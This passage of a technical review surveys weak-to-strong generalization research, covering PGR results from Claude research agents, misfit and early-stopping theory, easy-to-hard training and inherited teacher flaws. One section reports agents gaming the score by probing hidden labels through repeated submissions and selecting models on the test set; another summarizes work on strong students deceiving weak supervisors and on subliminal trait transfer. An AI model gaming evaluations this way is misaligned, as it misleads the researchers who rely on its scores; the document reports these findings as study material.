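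The researchers then applied the two best methods to tasks that the agents had not worked on. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 at judging mathematics answers. At judging code, its PGR was 0.47, about double the human-tuned result. The second method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code. That method relied heavily on the student's untrained judgments, which were much less accurate on code.

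#### One method step by step

One of the agents' methods estimates how much to trust each of the teacher's labels. It had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task.

1. Ask the untrained strong model which of two responses is better, using several wordings and both orders, and record how strongly it leans each way.
2. For each pair, note how confident the teacher is, how steady the strong model's leaning is, and whether the two agree.
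3. Use these features to estimate how often the teacher is right on pairs of that kind. This step uses no correct labels. It looks for the error rates that best explain the labels the teacher gave.
4. Combine the strong model's leaning with the teacher's label to get a probability for each possible answer, and train the student on these probabilities.
5. Replace the strong model's original leanings with the trained student's predictions and repeat the estimation and training twice.

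The combination in step 4 is Bayes' rule. If $y$ is the true answer, $w$ the teacher's label and $x$ the pair of responses, then

$$P(y \mid w, x) \propto P(w \mid y, x)\, P(y \mid x).$$

Suppose the strong model gives response A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on such pairs, the weights are $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$ for A and $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$ for B, so A still has a 73% chance of being better. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, A's chance falls to 31%.

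The researchers tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They found that the base model's leanings were too weak to correct many labels. If the strong model gives each response 50%, the formula's result depends only on the teacher's label. The researchers suspect that a better way of asking the model would have produced stronger leanings. Anthropic's summary calls the method tried on Sonnet 4 the agents' most effective one, but the technical report identifies it as the method with a PGR of 0.78, so the 0.97 method has apparently not been tested this way.

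Another of the agents' methods, overlap density, had a PGR of 0.75. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) had already proposed a concept with the same name, though Wen and colleagues call the agents' method an "alien" idea. The earlier concept concerns examples that contain both an easy pattern, which the teacher can use to label them, and a harder one that only the student can learn. For example, a hostile review might contain the word "terrible" and some sarcasm. The teacher labels it correctly because of the word, and the student can learn what the sarcasm means. The agents' version selects training examples whose weak labels fit the strong model's internal representation of the data.

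### Raising PGR without the teacher

Some agents found ways to score well without learning anything from the weak teacher. One noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually correct, and had the student always choose it. On the coding task, where the student had to judge whether a program was right, agents wrote tests and ran the programs to find out. Agents also sorted programs by which language model had probably written them, since some models wrote correct programs more often than others.

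Others exploited the scoring system. The agents couldn't see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time. An agent could therefore change only one prediction and see whether the score rose. With 1,000 test questions and a gap of 20 percentage points between the teacher and the model trained on ground truth, each correct answer adds 0.005 to the PGR, so the change in score reveals the label. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model from different random starting points, kept the one that did best on the test, and used it to train the next generation.

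Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries, though none of the researchers had predicted the tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at about ten across hundreds of hours of work. Testing on less familiar questions didn't expose the shortcuts in mathematics and coding, because the same patterns held in those questions.

PGR measures the student's final accuracy, regardless of whether the student learned from the teacher, its own earlier training or a quirk of the dataset. A high PGR is therefore evidence of successful weak supervision only if someone has also examined the method. Unlimited submissions also made the chat test set part of the search, so 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The 0.94 and 0.47 are better evidence because the researchers fixed the method before applying it to those tasks and adjusted only its settings.

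#### The wrong starting point

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that PGR should compare the student with the same model before training, not with its weak teacher. Suppose the strong model in the earlier example would have scored 75% when asked the questions before training. Training on the teacher's labels then lowered its score to 72%, but the PGR is still 0.6.

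In some of the chess experiments, strong models trained on labels from much weaker ones solved fewer puzzles than they had without any training. On several language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on correct labels. For these models, much of the gap that PGR measures was easy to close.

### How human supervision differs

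Burns and colleagues warn that their experiment may be easier than supervising a superhuman system, partly because a student may find human mistakes easier to imitate than a small model's. In their experiments, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller students did, perhaps because their earlier training hadn't prepared them to predict a small model's mistakes. Language models train on enormous amounts of human writing, so a capable model may learn to predict what its human supervisor would say instead of what is true.

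An extreme version of the experiment added the teacher's verdict to each question, as "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect", so the student could reproduce the labels just by reading them. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. No real supervisor's opinion is that easy to read, but the result shows that the gains depend on the student finding its teacher hard to imitate.

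The other difference is that the strong models had already been trained on human answers to similar tasks. GPT-4's original training data very probably included science questions like those in the test, and it included chess games by players rated 1800 or higher. The weak labels may have only had to bring out what the model had learned from human answers, but nobody will have written down the answers to questions beyond human ability.

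To test whether the effect occurs without such exposure, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label photographs for newer vision models that had learned only from unlabelled images. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. One student trained on its labels reached 60.7%, compared with 63.7% when trained on correct labels. A stronger student reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels. A student can therefore surpass its teacher at a task whose labels it has never seen, although the stronger student recovered a smaller share of its gap (a PGR of 0.42, compared with 0.58).

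Theory also supports the idea that weak labels bring out existing knowledge. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves, for a simplified network, that training on weak labels can bring out a feature the strong model learned in pretraining without erasing what it knows about other tasks. In that proof, though, the strong model surpasses its teacher by keeping abilities the teacher never had, which is a weaker result than outperforming the teacher on its own task.

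The small model in the original experiment may have had another advantage over human supervisors, because it trained on correct labels for the same kind of data that it later labelled. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) points out that people may have to judge material that is unfamiliar as well as difficult. It studies teachers trained on data noticeably different from the data they label. It proposes using several such teachers and having the student learn which one to rely on.

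Calculating PGR also requires correct answers, both to test the student and to train the model it is compared with, and a supervisor of superhuman systems won't have them. Burns and colleagues evaluated against correct answers many times while developing their methods, and the Claude agents received a score based on such answers after every submission. Without them, nobody could have distinguished the method that reached 0.97 from one that reached 0.23. Researchers can develop a method on tasks with known answers and hope it transfers, but the Sonnet 4 result shows that it may not.

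### Failures where the teacher cannot see them

A student can have a high PGR and still make its mistakes in the worst possible places. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, studied what happens when a student learns harmlessness from a weak teacher while a second goal pulls the other way. In one version, the student also trained on data that rewarded helpfulness. The researchers looked at cases that the student judged correctly when it learned harmlessness alone but got wrong once they added the second goal. Their score is the share of these new errors that the weak teacher would be unable to catch:

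$$\text{deception score} = \frac{\text{new errors on cases that only the strong model knows}}{\text{all new errors}}$$

A model counts as able to solve a case if, after training on correct labels, it assigns the right answer a probability of at least 75%. If the second goal causes 100 new errors, and 40 of them are on cases that the strong model can solve and the teacher can't, the score is 0.4.

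In the reward-modelling experiments, all the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some were above 0.5. The scores rose as the student became stronger or the teacher weaker. Some increase was inevitable, because a stronger student knows more things that its teacher doesn't. But in the pairings the researchers examined, the score grew faster than the share of cases where only the student knew the answer. The researchers conclude that stronger models are probably more inclined to deceive weak supervisors.

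The data may have a simpler explanation. A teacher's labels are less reliable on cases it doesn't know, so they train the student less strongly towards harmlessness there, and a competing goal can more easily override that training. This could produce the same pattern even if the student has no representation of what its teacher knows. The score did not improve when the researchers used only labels that were both correct and confident. That also fits the simpler explanation, because removing the doubtful labels leaves the student with even less training on the cases its teacher doesn't know. The researchers acknowledge a similar ambiguity in their tests without a second goal.

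On either account, a supervisor who checks only familiar cases will overestimate how well the student behaves. Training through a model of intermediate ability lowered the scores somewhat, perhaps because the intermediate model had learned some cases that the original teacher had not.

### Correct labels for easier tasks

A supervisor who can't label hard problems reliably may still be able to label easy ones. Hase and colleagues tested whether correct labels on easy questions are enough. They replaced PGR with a score that starts from the untrained model:

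$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{hard} - \text{untrained}}$$

Each of the three terms is a model's score on hard questions after learning from easy questions, hard questions or none. On school science, university-level science, general knowledge and word problems, the result was usually between 70% and 100%. For instance, models that learned from high-school questions did almost as well on university questions as models that learned from other university questions. Labels for easy questions could even be the better choice, since labels for hard questions cost more and contain more mistakes. Hase and colleagues think easy examples bring out what the model already knows about questions of any difficulty.

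In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to assess each step of a solution, using problems from the easiest three of the MATH dataset's five difficulty levels. They then used this model, the judge, to assess solutions to problems from levels 4 and 5. When a 34-billion-parameter model wrote 1,024 solutions to each test problem, the judge helped it reach 52.5% accuracy across all levels. Without a judge, models trained on easy problems reached at most 46.0% by majority vote over 256 solutions. The judge helped most on the harder problems.

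Using the judge as a reward for a 7-billion-parameter model gave less convincing results.

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| Fine-tuning on easy levels | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on easy problems, without the judge | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on all problems, with the judge | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

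The model that learned only from easy labels beat the one fine-tuned on every level. But almost all the improvement from reinforcement learning was on easy problems. On hard problems, the score rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, which is about three more problems out of roughly 260. With a form of preference tuning, adding hard problems to the training lowered the score on hard problems from 16.0% to 10.7%.

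Other results are also mixed. Burns and colleagues found that training on easy chess puzzles improved a model's average score but not its success on the hardest puzzles. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that training on only easy or only hard data does not transfer well to other difficulty levels. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on small problems helped with larger ones of the same kind for every method tested except plain supervised fine-tuning, and that reinforcement learning transferred best.

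Part of the disagreement comes from how difficulty is measured. Hase and colleagues relied mostly on human measures, such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps, while *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* ranked questions by how difficult they are for models. A university biology question may be hard for most people but easy for a model trained on the textbook, and training on easy labeled questions is enough to get the model to answer it. Human difficulty is the more relevant measure for supervision, because it determines which problems people can label. The evidence that easy labels are enough is much weaker for problems that are also hard for the model, and Hase and colleagues saw signs that performance drops when the test questions are far harder than the training ones.

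## What decides which of a teacher's errors the student copies?

The linear students that Li and Cai study inherit one part of the error in a teacher's labels and filter out the rest. Fitting a straight line shows why the error splits this way.

Suppose the right answers to four questions are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the student can only give answers that lie on a straight line. Teachers A and B make errors of the same size on every question. Their answers differ only on the two middle questions, where A answers too low and B too high.

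| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| Teacher A | 13 | 19 | 29 | 43 | 5 |
| Student of A | 11 | 21 | 31 | 41 | 1 |
| Teacher B | 13 | 21 | 31 | 43 | 5 |
| Student of B | 12 | 22 | 32 | 42 | 4 |

Teacher A's errors (3, −1, −1, 3) consist of a constant error of 1 plus a bend of 2, −2, −2, 2. A straight line can reproduce the constant but not the bend, so the student inherits a squared error of 1. Teacher B's errors (3, 1, 1, 3) consist of a constant error of 2 plus a smaller bend, and the student inherits a squared error of 4.

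### Gain and disagreement

The general version needs only the theorem of Pythagoras. Let $f$ be the right answers and $g = f + e$ the teacher's labels, where $e$ is the teacher's error. Let $P$ replace any set of answers with the closest set that the student can express. For a linear student, $P$ is a projection, so the trained student answers $Pg = Pf + Pe$, and its error is

$$Pg - f = Pe - (f - Pf).$$

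The two parts on the right are perpendicular, so their squares add. Writing $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ for the mean square over all questions, and $A = \lVert f - Pf\rVert^2$ for the student's floor (the error it would have even with correct labels),

$$\text{student's error} = A + \lVert Pe\rVert^2, \qquad \text{teacher's error} = \lVert Pe\rVert^2 + \lVert e - Pe\rVert^2.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the student's gain:

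$$\text{gain} = \lVert e - Pe\rVert^2 - A.$$

In the straight-line example the floor is zero, so the gains are 4 and 1.

With a zero floor, the part of the labels that the student fails to fit consists entirely of the teacher's error. The gain then equals the mean squared disagreement between student and teacher, which Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call the misfit. Their theorem covers more than linear students. It requires the truth to be among the functions the student can express, and those functions to form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two also belongs to the set. Then

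$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} - \text{misfit}.$$

The proof is geometric. The trained student is the point in the set nearest to the teacher. The truth is also in the set, and because the set is convex, so is the straight path from the student to the truth. Moving along that path cannot lead closer to the teacher, because the student is already the nearest point. The angle at the student between the teacher and the truth is therefore at least 90°, so the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the squared distance from teacher to student plus the squared distance from student to truth.

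When the floor is above zero, a student's disagreement with its teacher may not be a gain. A student trained on a perfect teacher's labels disagrees with the teacher by $A$, and all of that disagreement is a loss. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the strong and weak models in their simulations, the misfit almost exactly matched the loss in accuracy. The same happened without a swap when they gave both networks very little pretraining data. The smaller network had then learned the better representation, so it was the stronger model in the theorem's sense.

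In the ordinary direction, the gain was close to the misfit both in simulations and in predicting properties of molecules, such as solubility. The researchers also used the theorem to choose among eight students with different teachers, by subtracting each student's misfit from its teacher's error. On one dataset this picked the best student. The subtraction gave an error of 0.90 for that student, but its actual error was 1.07, so the theorem's conditions held only roughly. The method requires the teachers' true errors, which a developer can't measure without correct labels.

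Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extend the result to classification in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*. The functions a real network can express rarely form a convex set, so the paper also proves a version for averages of $k$ strong models, with an extra error term that vanishes as $k$ grows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) drops the convexity requirement and gives an explicit formula for the leftover error. The student is then guaranteed to outperform its teacher only if this error is small enough.

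### Accurate teachers and useful teachers

Teachers A and B show that accuracy alone does not determine how useful a teacher is to a given student. Li and Cai prove that knowing the size of every teacher's error and how strongly each pair of errors is correlated isn't enough either. If the student's pattern space and the space outside it are both large enough, the student's error could still lie anywhere from $A$ to $A$ plus the whole error of the labels.

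This matters when a developer blends several teachers. Suppose teacher C has a squared error of 10, but the student would inherit a squared error of only 0.1 from it. Teacher D has a squared error of 1, and the student would inherit all of it. If the teachers' errors are uncorrelated, the standard way of combining forecasts weights each teacher by the inverse of its squared error, which gives D 91% of the weight. A student with a zero floor would then have a squared error of 0.83. Giving C 91% of the weight instead would lower the student's squared error to 0.09.

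Choosing the teacher that produces the largest gain is no better. A student that cuts its teacher's error from 20 to 2 gains more than one that cuts it from 3 to 1, but is the worse model.

In simulations by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the teacher's errors were unstructured and 0.34 when they were structured. Li and Cai constructed the structured errors deliberately, and they leave open how often accuracy and value diverge this much in real teachers.

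#### Two worlds that look the same

A developer might hope to find the more useful teacher by studying a large number of unlabelled questions. Li and Cai construct a case in which this is impossible. Each question has three features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equal to +1 or −1 as if by a coin toss. The student can use $u$ and $z$ but has no access to $v$. The two teachers answer

$$g_1 = 2u + z + v, \qquad g_2 = -2u + z - v.$$

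In the first world, the right answer is $\tfrac12 u + v$. In the second world it is the exact opposite, $-\tfrac12 u - v$. The questions, the teachers' answers and the students trained on those answers are identical in both worlds, but the errors are not:

| Mean squared error | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of teacher 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Teacher 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
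| Student of teacher 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

In the first world, training on teacher 1 makes the student worse and training on teacher 2 makes it better. In the second world the reverse is true. The best blend for the student gives teacher 1 a weight of 5/8 in the first world and 3/8 in the second. The developer cannot tell which world they are in, however much unlabelled data they collect or however many trial students they train. The safest choice is to weight the teachers equally, which adds 0.25 to the error in either world.

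One correct label would settle it. When $u$ and $v$ are both +1, the right answer is 1.5 in the first world and −1.5 in the second. Real labels contain noise, so a developer needs more of them, but the number depends mainly on how many teachers there are to choose among. With $m$ teachers and $n$ correct labels, the expected extra error from choosing imperfect weights is at most

$$\frac{v_0^2\,(m-1)}{n},$$

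where $v_0^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared label for any question. With five teachers, $v_0^2 = 4$ and 400 labels, this comes to 0.04. The number of features in the student does not appear in the formula, so choosing among teachers can take far fewer correct labels than training a large student on correct labels alone. Li and Cai warn that a random sample may miss rare questions, however, and the teachers may differ most on exactly those.

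### Neighbours that correct a wrong label

A student that can learn only a limited set of patterns cannot reproduce errors that don't fit them. A more flexible student could reproduce these errors but may still drop them if it treats similar questions alike. Suppose a teacher labels six near-identical film reviews and gets one wrong. A student that gives all six the same label must disagree with the teacher on either one review or five, and training favours disagreeing on one. The effect is similar to having several teachers label the same question and using the most common answer.

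*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) turns this into error bounds. Its central condition, called expansion, is that wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours. In the form that *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* uses, let $U$ be any sufficiently large group of the bad examples $B$, and let $\mathcal N(U)$ be its neighbours. Expansion from $B$ into the good examples $G$ requires

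$$\Pr(\mathcal N(U) \mid G) > c \cdot \Pr(U \mid B).$$

For instance, if $c = 2$, any large enough group containing a tenth of the bad examples must have more than a fifth of the good ones as neighbours. The same reasoning applies to questions the teacher left unlabelled, because a student that answers consistently can extend labels to them from their neighbours.

The condition fails when a teacher is wrong about a whole isolated category. The neighbours of a sarcastic review are mostly sarcastic too, so if the teacher mislabels every sarcastic review, their labels reinforce the error. Reviews that pair sarcasm with an obvious cue, like the one described earlier, can help because they resemble the ones the teacher gets wrong.

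### Stopping before the errors arrive

A student can also benefit from learning the truth faster than it learns the teacher's errors. Medvedev and colleagues analysed this in 2025 with random feature networks, which have a random, fixed first layer and train only the output weights. The teacher fits the truth as well as its limited number of neurons allows. The student is far wider and can reproduce the teacher completely, so the misfit theorem predicts no gain if training runs to the end.

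Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, work out what happens before then. After training for a time $t$, the student has copied a share

$$1 - e^{-\psi t}$$

of each component of the teacher's answers, where $\psi$ is large for simple patterns and small for complicated ones. If the truth is a simple pattern with $\psi = 1$ and an error is a complicated one with $\psi = 0.01$, then at $t = 5$ the student has copied 99% of the truth and 5% of the error. At $t = 500$ it has copied 99% of the error as well.

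Early stopping can reduce the student's error to about $L^2$ at best, where $L$ is the teacher's mean squared error and the problem is scaled so that the right answers have a mean square of 1. Because the teacher is the best fit its neurons allow, its answers are the truth shrunk to $1 - L$ times its size, plus an unrelated pattern with a mean square of $L(1-L)$. Early stopping can remove the unrelated pattern, but it cannot undo the shrinkage. If $L = 0.1$, the unrelated pattern accounts for 0.09 of the teacher's error and the shrinkage for 0.01, so the best possible student has an error of about 0.01.

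Oliveira and Paquette show that stopping training at the right time achieves this order of improvement when the truth is a single pattern of fixed complexity and the teacher has enough neurons to begin learning it. When the truth mixes simple and complicated patterns, each may need a different stopping time, and the improvement can be smaller. For networks with the common ReLU activation, the result assumes that certain random quantities behave like Gaussian ones. Oliveira and Paquette have not proved this assumption, but their simulations closely match the formulas.

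#### Correcting a teacher that overfitted

Ridge regression has a similar effect to early stopping. It fits a linear model while penalising large coefficients, and a weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Too small a penalty lets the model fit the noise in its training data. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a teacher trained this way on noisy correct labels and a student trained the same way on the teacher's labels. In their setting, the best penalty for the teacher is

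$$\lambda^\star = \sigma^2 \times \frac{\text{number of features}}{\text{number of examples}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. If the teacher's penalty is below $\lambda^\star$, the student can beat it by applying a suitable penalty of its own, which shrinks some of the noise that the teacher fitted. With fewer examples than features, the student may need a penalty within a particular range, and sometimes none works. If the teacher's penalty is at or above $\lambda^\star$, the student never wins.

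A student can beat even a perfectly tuned teacher if its penalty suits the task better than the teacher's does, for example by lightly penalizing the features that matter. Moniri and Hassani suggest that better pretraining could give a strong model this advantage.

### What pretraining contributes

Moniri and Hassani also consider a task with an easy part, specific to the task, and a hard part that many tasks share. The teacher can learn only the easy part. A student that already knows the hard part from pretraining can learn the easy part from the teacher's labels and end up with both.

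The student in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* needs less prior knowledge. That knowledge is limited to a small subspace containing the relevant feature, and training has to find the feature's direction within it. For a subspace of $s$ dimensions, the number of training steps grows roughly as $s^{3/2}$, regardless of the input's dimension. In a simulation with 1,024 input dimensions and a 128-dimensional subspace, the student's suitable neurons reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the feature (1 would be perfect), while neurons for another task kept an alignment near 1.0 with that task's feature.

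Ordinary training on the task's true reward made many of those other neurons forget their feature. But the two students differed in their inputs as well as in who supplied their labels. The weak-to-strong student chose inputs from the relevant subspace, while the other trained on random inputs. In the proof, the weak-to-strong student's alignment error cannot fall below the teacher's.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that pretraining is essential for large language models. In their mathematical model, the right answer depends on one hidden direction in a space of $d$ dimensions. An untrained student starts in a random direction, whose correlation with the right one is about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.01 when $d$ is 10,000. From that start, training on a number of examples proportional to $d$ fails on the hard tasks they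 consider, even with correct labels.

They represent pretraining as a procedure that finds the most prominent direction in unlabelled data. If that direction is close enough to the right one, the student starts in a region where training on weak labels pulls it towards the truth. At a distance $r$ from the truth, the pull is at least

$$\mu r^2 - \varphi r,$$

where $\mu$ measures how strongly correct labels would attract the student and $\varphi$ limits the misleading effect of the teacher's errors. The pull is positive as long as $r$ is greater than $\varphi/\mu$. A pretrained student therefore approaches the truth up to a point and then stalls at a distance set by the teacher's bias. The region in which the proof holds is very small, at most 0.6° to 6.1° around the right direction in the three examples they calculate. In their simulations, students succeeded from as far away as about 50°.

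Yao and colleagues also tested 154 checkpoints, or saved stages of pretraining, from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. The teachers, models from the same families with about a billion parameters, labelled which responses were more helpful or harmless. Only later checkpoints beat these teachers, and their accuracy then levelled off and fluctuated. Checkpoints did better when a linear classifier could more easily read the relevant concept from their internal activations.

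The failures at the start are less surprising given that a 7-billion-parameter model early in pretraining may know less than a fully trained 1-billion-parameter model. The random feature results also show that a student can beat its teacher without pretraining. Yao and colleagues accept this and limit their claim to how the effect arises in language models.

### When training on weak labels falls short

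Training for too long can undo the gain in several of these settings. With enough training, the random feature student ends up with exactly its teacher's error. In simulations by Yao and colleagues, long training slowly moved the student's error back towards the teacher's.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) finds the same pattern in a network that learns its own features. The paper uses artificial images that contain easy signals, hard signals or both, plus random noise. In a picture of a dog, for instance, the face might be an easy signal and the tail a hard one. The weak teacher can use only the easy signals, so it does no better than chance on images that contain only hard ones. The student can still learn the hard signals from images that contain both, because the teacher labels most of those images correctly.

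With plenty of data, the student reaches almost perfect accuracy while still disagreeing with some of the teacher's labels. If training continues until the student fits every label, its error returns to near the teacher's. With less data, the student memorises the noise in individual images to fit the wrong labels. This does little harm if it has seen enough images to learn the hard signals, but below a certain amount of data its accuracy suffers.

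Correcting the labels before training has limits too. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* assumes that a model has several hidden ways of responding, and that alignment should change only how often it uses each one. Label refinement shows the strong model some weakly labelled examples, lets it infer which way of responding they call for, and has it write new labels. If the task always calls for the same way of responding, but the model infers it correctly only 80% of the time, a fifth of the new labels will come from the wrong one. Producing more labels by the same method will not change that share.

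The paper proves that refinement, like direct training on the weak labels, fails to recover the truth in this setting. A procedure that works backwards from the mixed labels can recover it, but it is too idealised for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. In an experiment on grade-school mathematics, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weak models' answers. Training on refined answers did not match training on answers from a capable model.

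This does not contradict the misfit theorem, which guarantees that a student improves on its teacher but not that it reaches the truth. The inherited error $\lVert Pe\rVert^2$ remains however many labels the teacher supplies. It is likely to be large when the teacher relies on a misleading cue that the student can also detect. If a teacher tends to rate longer answers as better, a student that can measure length will learn the same preference, which will look like a simple, consistent pattern. Early stopping won't help if the student learns that pattern as quickly as the truth, and neighbouring examples won't help if they share the cue.

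### From linear students to language models

The exact formulas in this theory apply to squared error and to students with fixed features, such as a pretrained network in which only the last layer is trained. Full fine-tuning also changes the features, which lets a large language model fit almost any set of labels, including wrong ones. The formula for the gain would give such a student no advantage over its teacher, but Burns and colleagues found larger gains when they updated the whole model than when they trained only a last layer. A student's inability to express its teacher's errors therefore cannot fully explain the gains in language models.

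What a model learns first probably matters more. Short fine-tuning often changes a network so little that it behaves approximately like a linear model. Its pretrained features then determine which patterns it learns quickly, and a brief training run may end before it has learned the teacher's more irregular mistakes. This fits what Burns and colleagues saw when the gap between teacher and student was large, where accuracy rose and then fell. The linear model is still only an analogy, though, because nobody can yet list the patterns a large language model will learn quickly and use them to predict which errors it will copy.

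The result about unlabelled data depends less on linearity. If the right answers changed but the questions and the teachers' answers stayed the same, a developer with only unlabelled data would see no difference, whatever kind of model the student is. The developer can rule out some possibilities by making assumptions about the teachers, such as how they were trained or that their errors are independent. But unlabelled data cannot confirm those assumptions, so checking them still takes some correct answers.

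## Which flaws have students been found to inherit?

A developer who wants to keep a teacher's flaws out of a student has to find them first. Wrong labels are easy to find with an answer key, but bad habits in correct answers, such as sounding certain about everything, are not. Some traits even pass through data, such as lists of numbers, that show no trace of them, so reading every example would not help.

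### Wrong labels

Students can copy wrong labels almost perfectly. In *Distilling Directional Verification*, Seo and Lim (2026) trained small models to name a person's child when given the parent. Each of the 1,500 training questions had one label, usually a name that other language models had picked from a list. Seo and Lim then tested the students on the same questions. The table shows the results for a student with 4 billion parameters.

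| Source of the labels | Labels that are correct | Student's answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 14.1% | 13.9% |
| One teacher | 81.1% | 80.5% |
| Four teachers combined | 91.5% | 90.7% |
| Ground truth | 100% | 98.9% |

Before scoring, the researchers matched each answer to the most similar name on a fixed list, so spelling mistakes were not penalized. In their main experiments, with a 0.6-billion-parameter student, the matched answer was the assigned label on more than 97% of the questions, however good or bad the labels were. About 80% to 98% of the answers copied the label exactly.

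The teachers made mistakes because language models have difficulty recalling a fact in reverse. When asked to pick Susana Dosamantes's child from a set of candidates, the teachers chose Diego Luna instead of Paulina Rubio because they assigned his name a higher probability even before they were given the parent's name. In more than 90% of the errors in such labels, the wrong name was likewise already more probable than the right one.

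Seo and Lim avoided many of these errors by scoring each possible child by the probability the teachers gave to the mother's name after the child's, which was the direction the teachers had learned. This raised label accuracy to 90.7%, from 75.2% with the best untuned correction for familiar names. The student's accuracy, without the matching step, rose from 63.3% to 78.0%. For famous parents with little-known children, the other direction worked better, so a developer has to know which person the teacher's training data covers more.

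Students correct their teachers when a wrong label conflicts with something else they have learned, such as other teachers' answers to the same question, the labels of similar questions, or their own earlier knowledge. Seo and Lim's students had almost none of these. Each question had a single label, and learning about one family's children helps little in answering questions about another's. Without the labels, students named the right child less than 3% of the time. The main experiment also repeated each label roughly 25 times, which is enough for a model to memorise it.

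Testing on the training questions isolates the effect of label quality, as Seo and Lim intended, but shows little about how a student would answer new questions. For arbitrary facts like these, the labels have to be right before training starts.

### Habits that an answer key misses

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the students competitive with ChatGPT, but targeted tests showed little improvement on tasks that the training data hardly covered. The students had copied ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy.

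A student can learn to invent facts even when every training example is correct. When the teacher plainly states a fact that the student doesn't know, the student learns to answer similar questions just as plainly, and may then make up an answer. In a related result from 2024, Gekhman and colleagues found that as a model learned fine-tuning examples containing facts new to it, it gave more wrong answers about facts it had known before.

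*Learning to Learn from Context* gives a recent example of skills and facts transferring unevenly. After fine-tuning on a teacher's answers, the student's score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, rose from 57.7 to 71.7, while its score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 20.9 to 18.7. The fall is small, and a gain in general knowledge was unlikely because the data were meant to teach the use of supplied documents.

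In the same experiment, as mentioned earlier, the strongest teacher had the weakest student on CL-bench. All the students trained on the same questions, with answers from different teachers.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student after fine-tuning | Student after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9 | 19.8 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9 | 22.8 | 24.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0 | 19.7 | – |

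The weakest student was only 0.1 points behind the next, or about two of the benchmark's 1,899 tasks. Kimi-K3's student did no better than GLM-5.2's, even though Kimi-K3 itself scored six points higher than GLM-5.2. The best student and its teacher were both Qwen models, so the teacher's way of reasoning may have been easier for the student to learn. Three teachers and one student model are too few to test that explanation.

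Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap between the other two students' scores on CL-bench. On CL-bench Life, a companion test less like the training data, they still scored 9.1 and 13.8, in the same order as their teachers. Reinforcement learning on one kind of task can therefore hide a teacher's influence that still affects results on another kind.

Lack of variety is another flaw that checking answers one at a time cannot find, because each answer may be fine on its own. *Learning to Learn from Context* found that documents written entirely by language models were logically simple and very alike, and that students trained on them improved little. It used altered public documents instead. A student's own answers can also become less varied, which may be why Gemma-2-2B solved fewer problems within twenty attempts after training on its own unchecked solutions.

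### Traits that the data do not mention

Students trained on Olmo 3's preference pairs became more sycophantic even though the pairs contained no examples of sycophancy. Cloud and colleagues reported a more extreme case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They made a teacher model prefer owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers. A student trained on the remaining lists then named the owl as its favourite animal.

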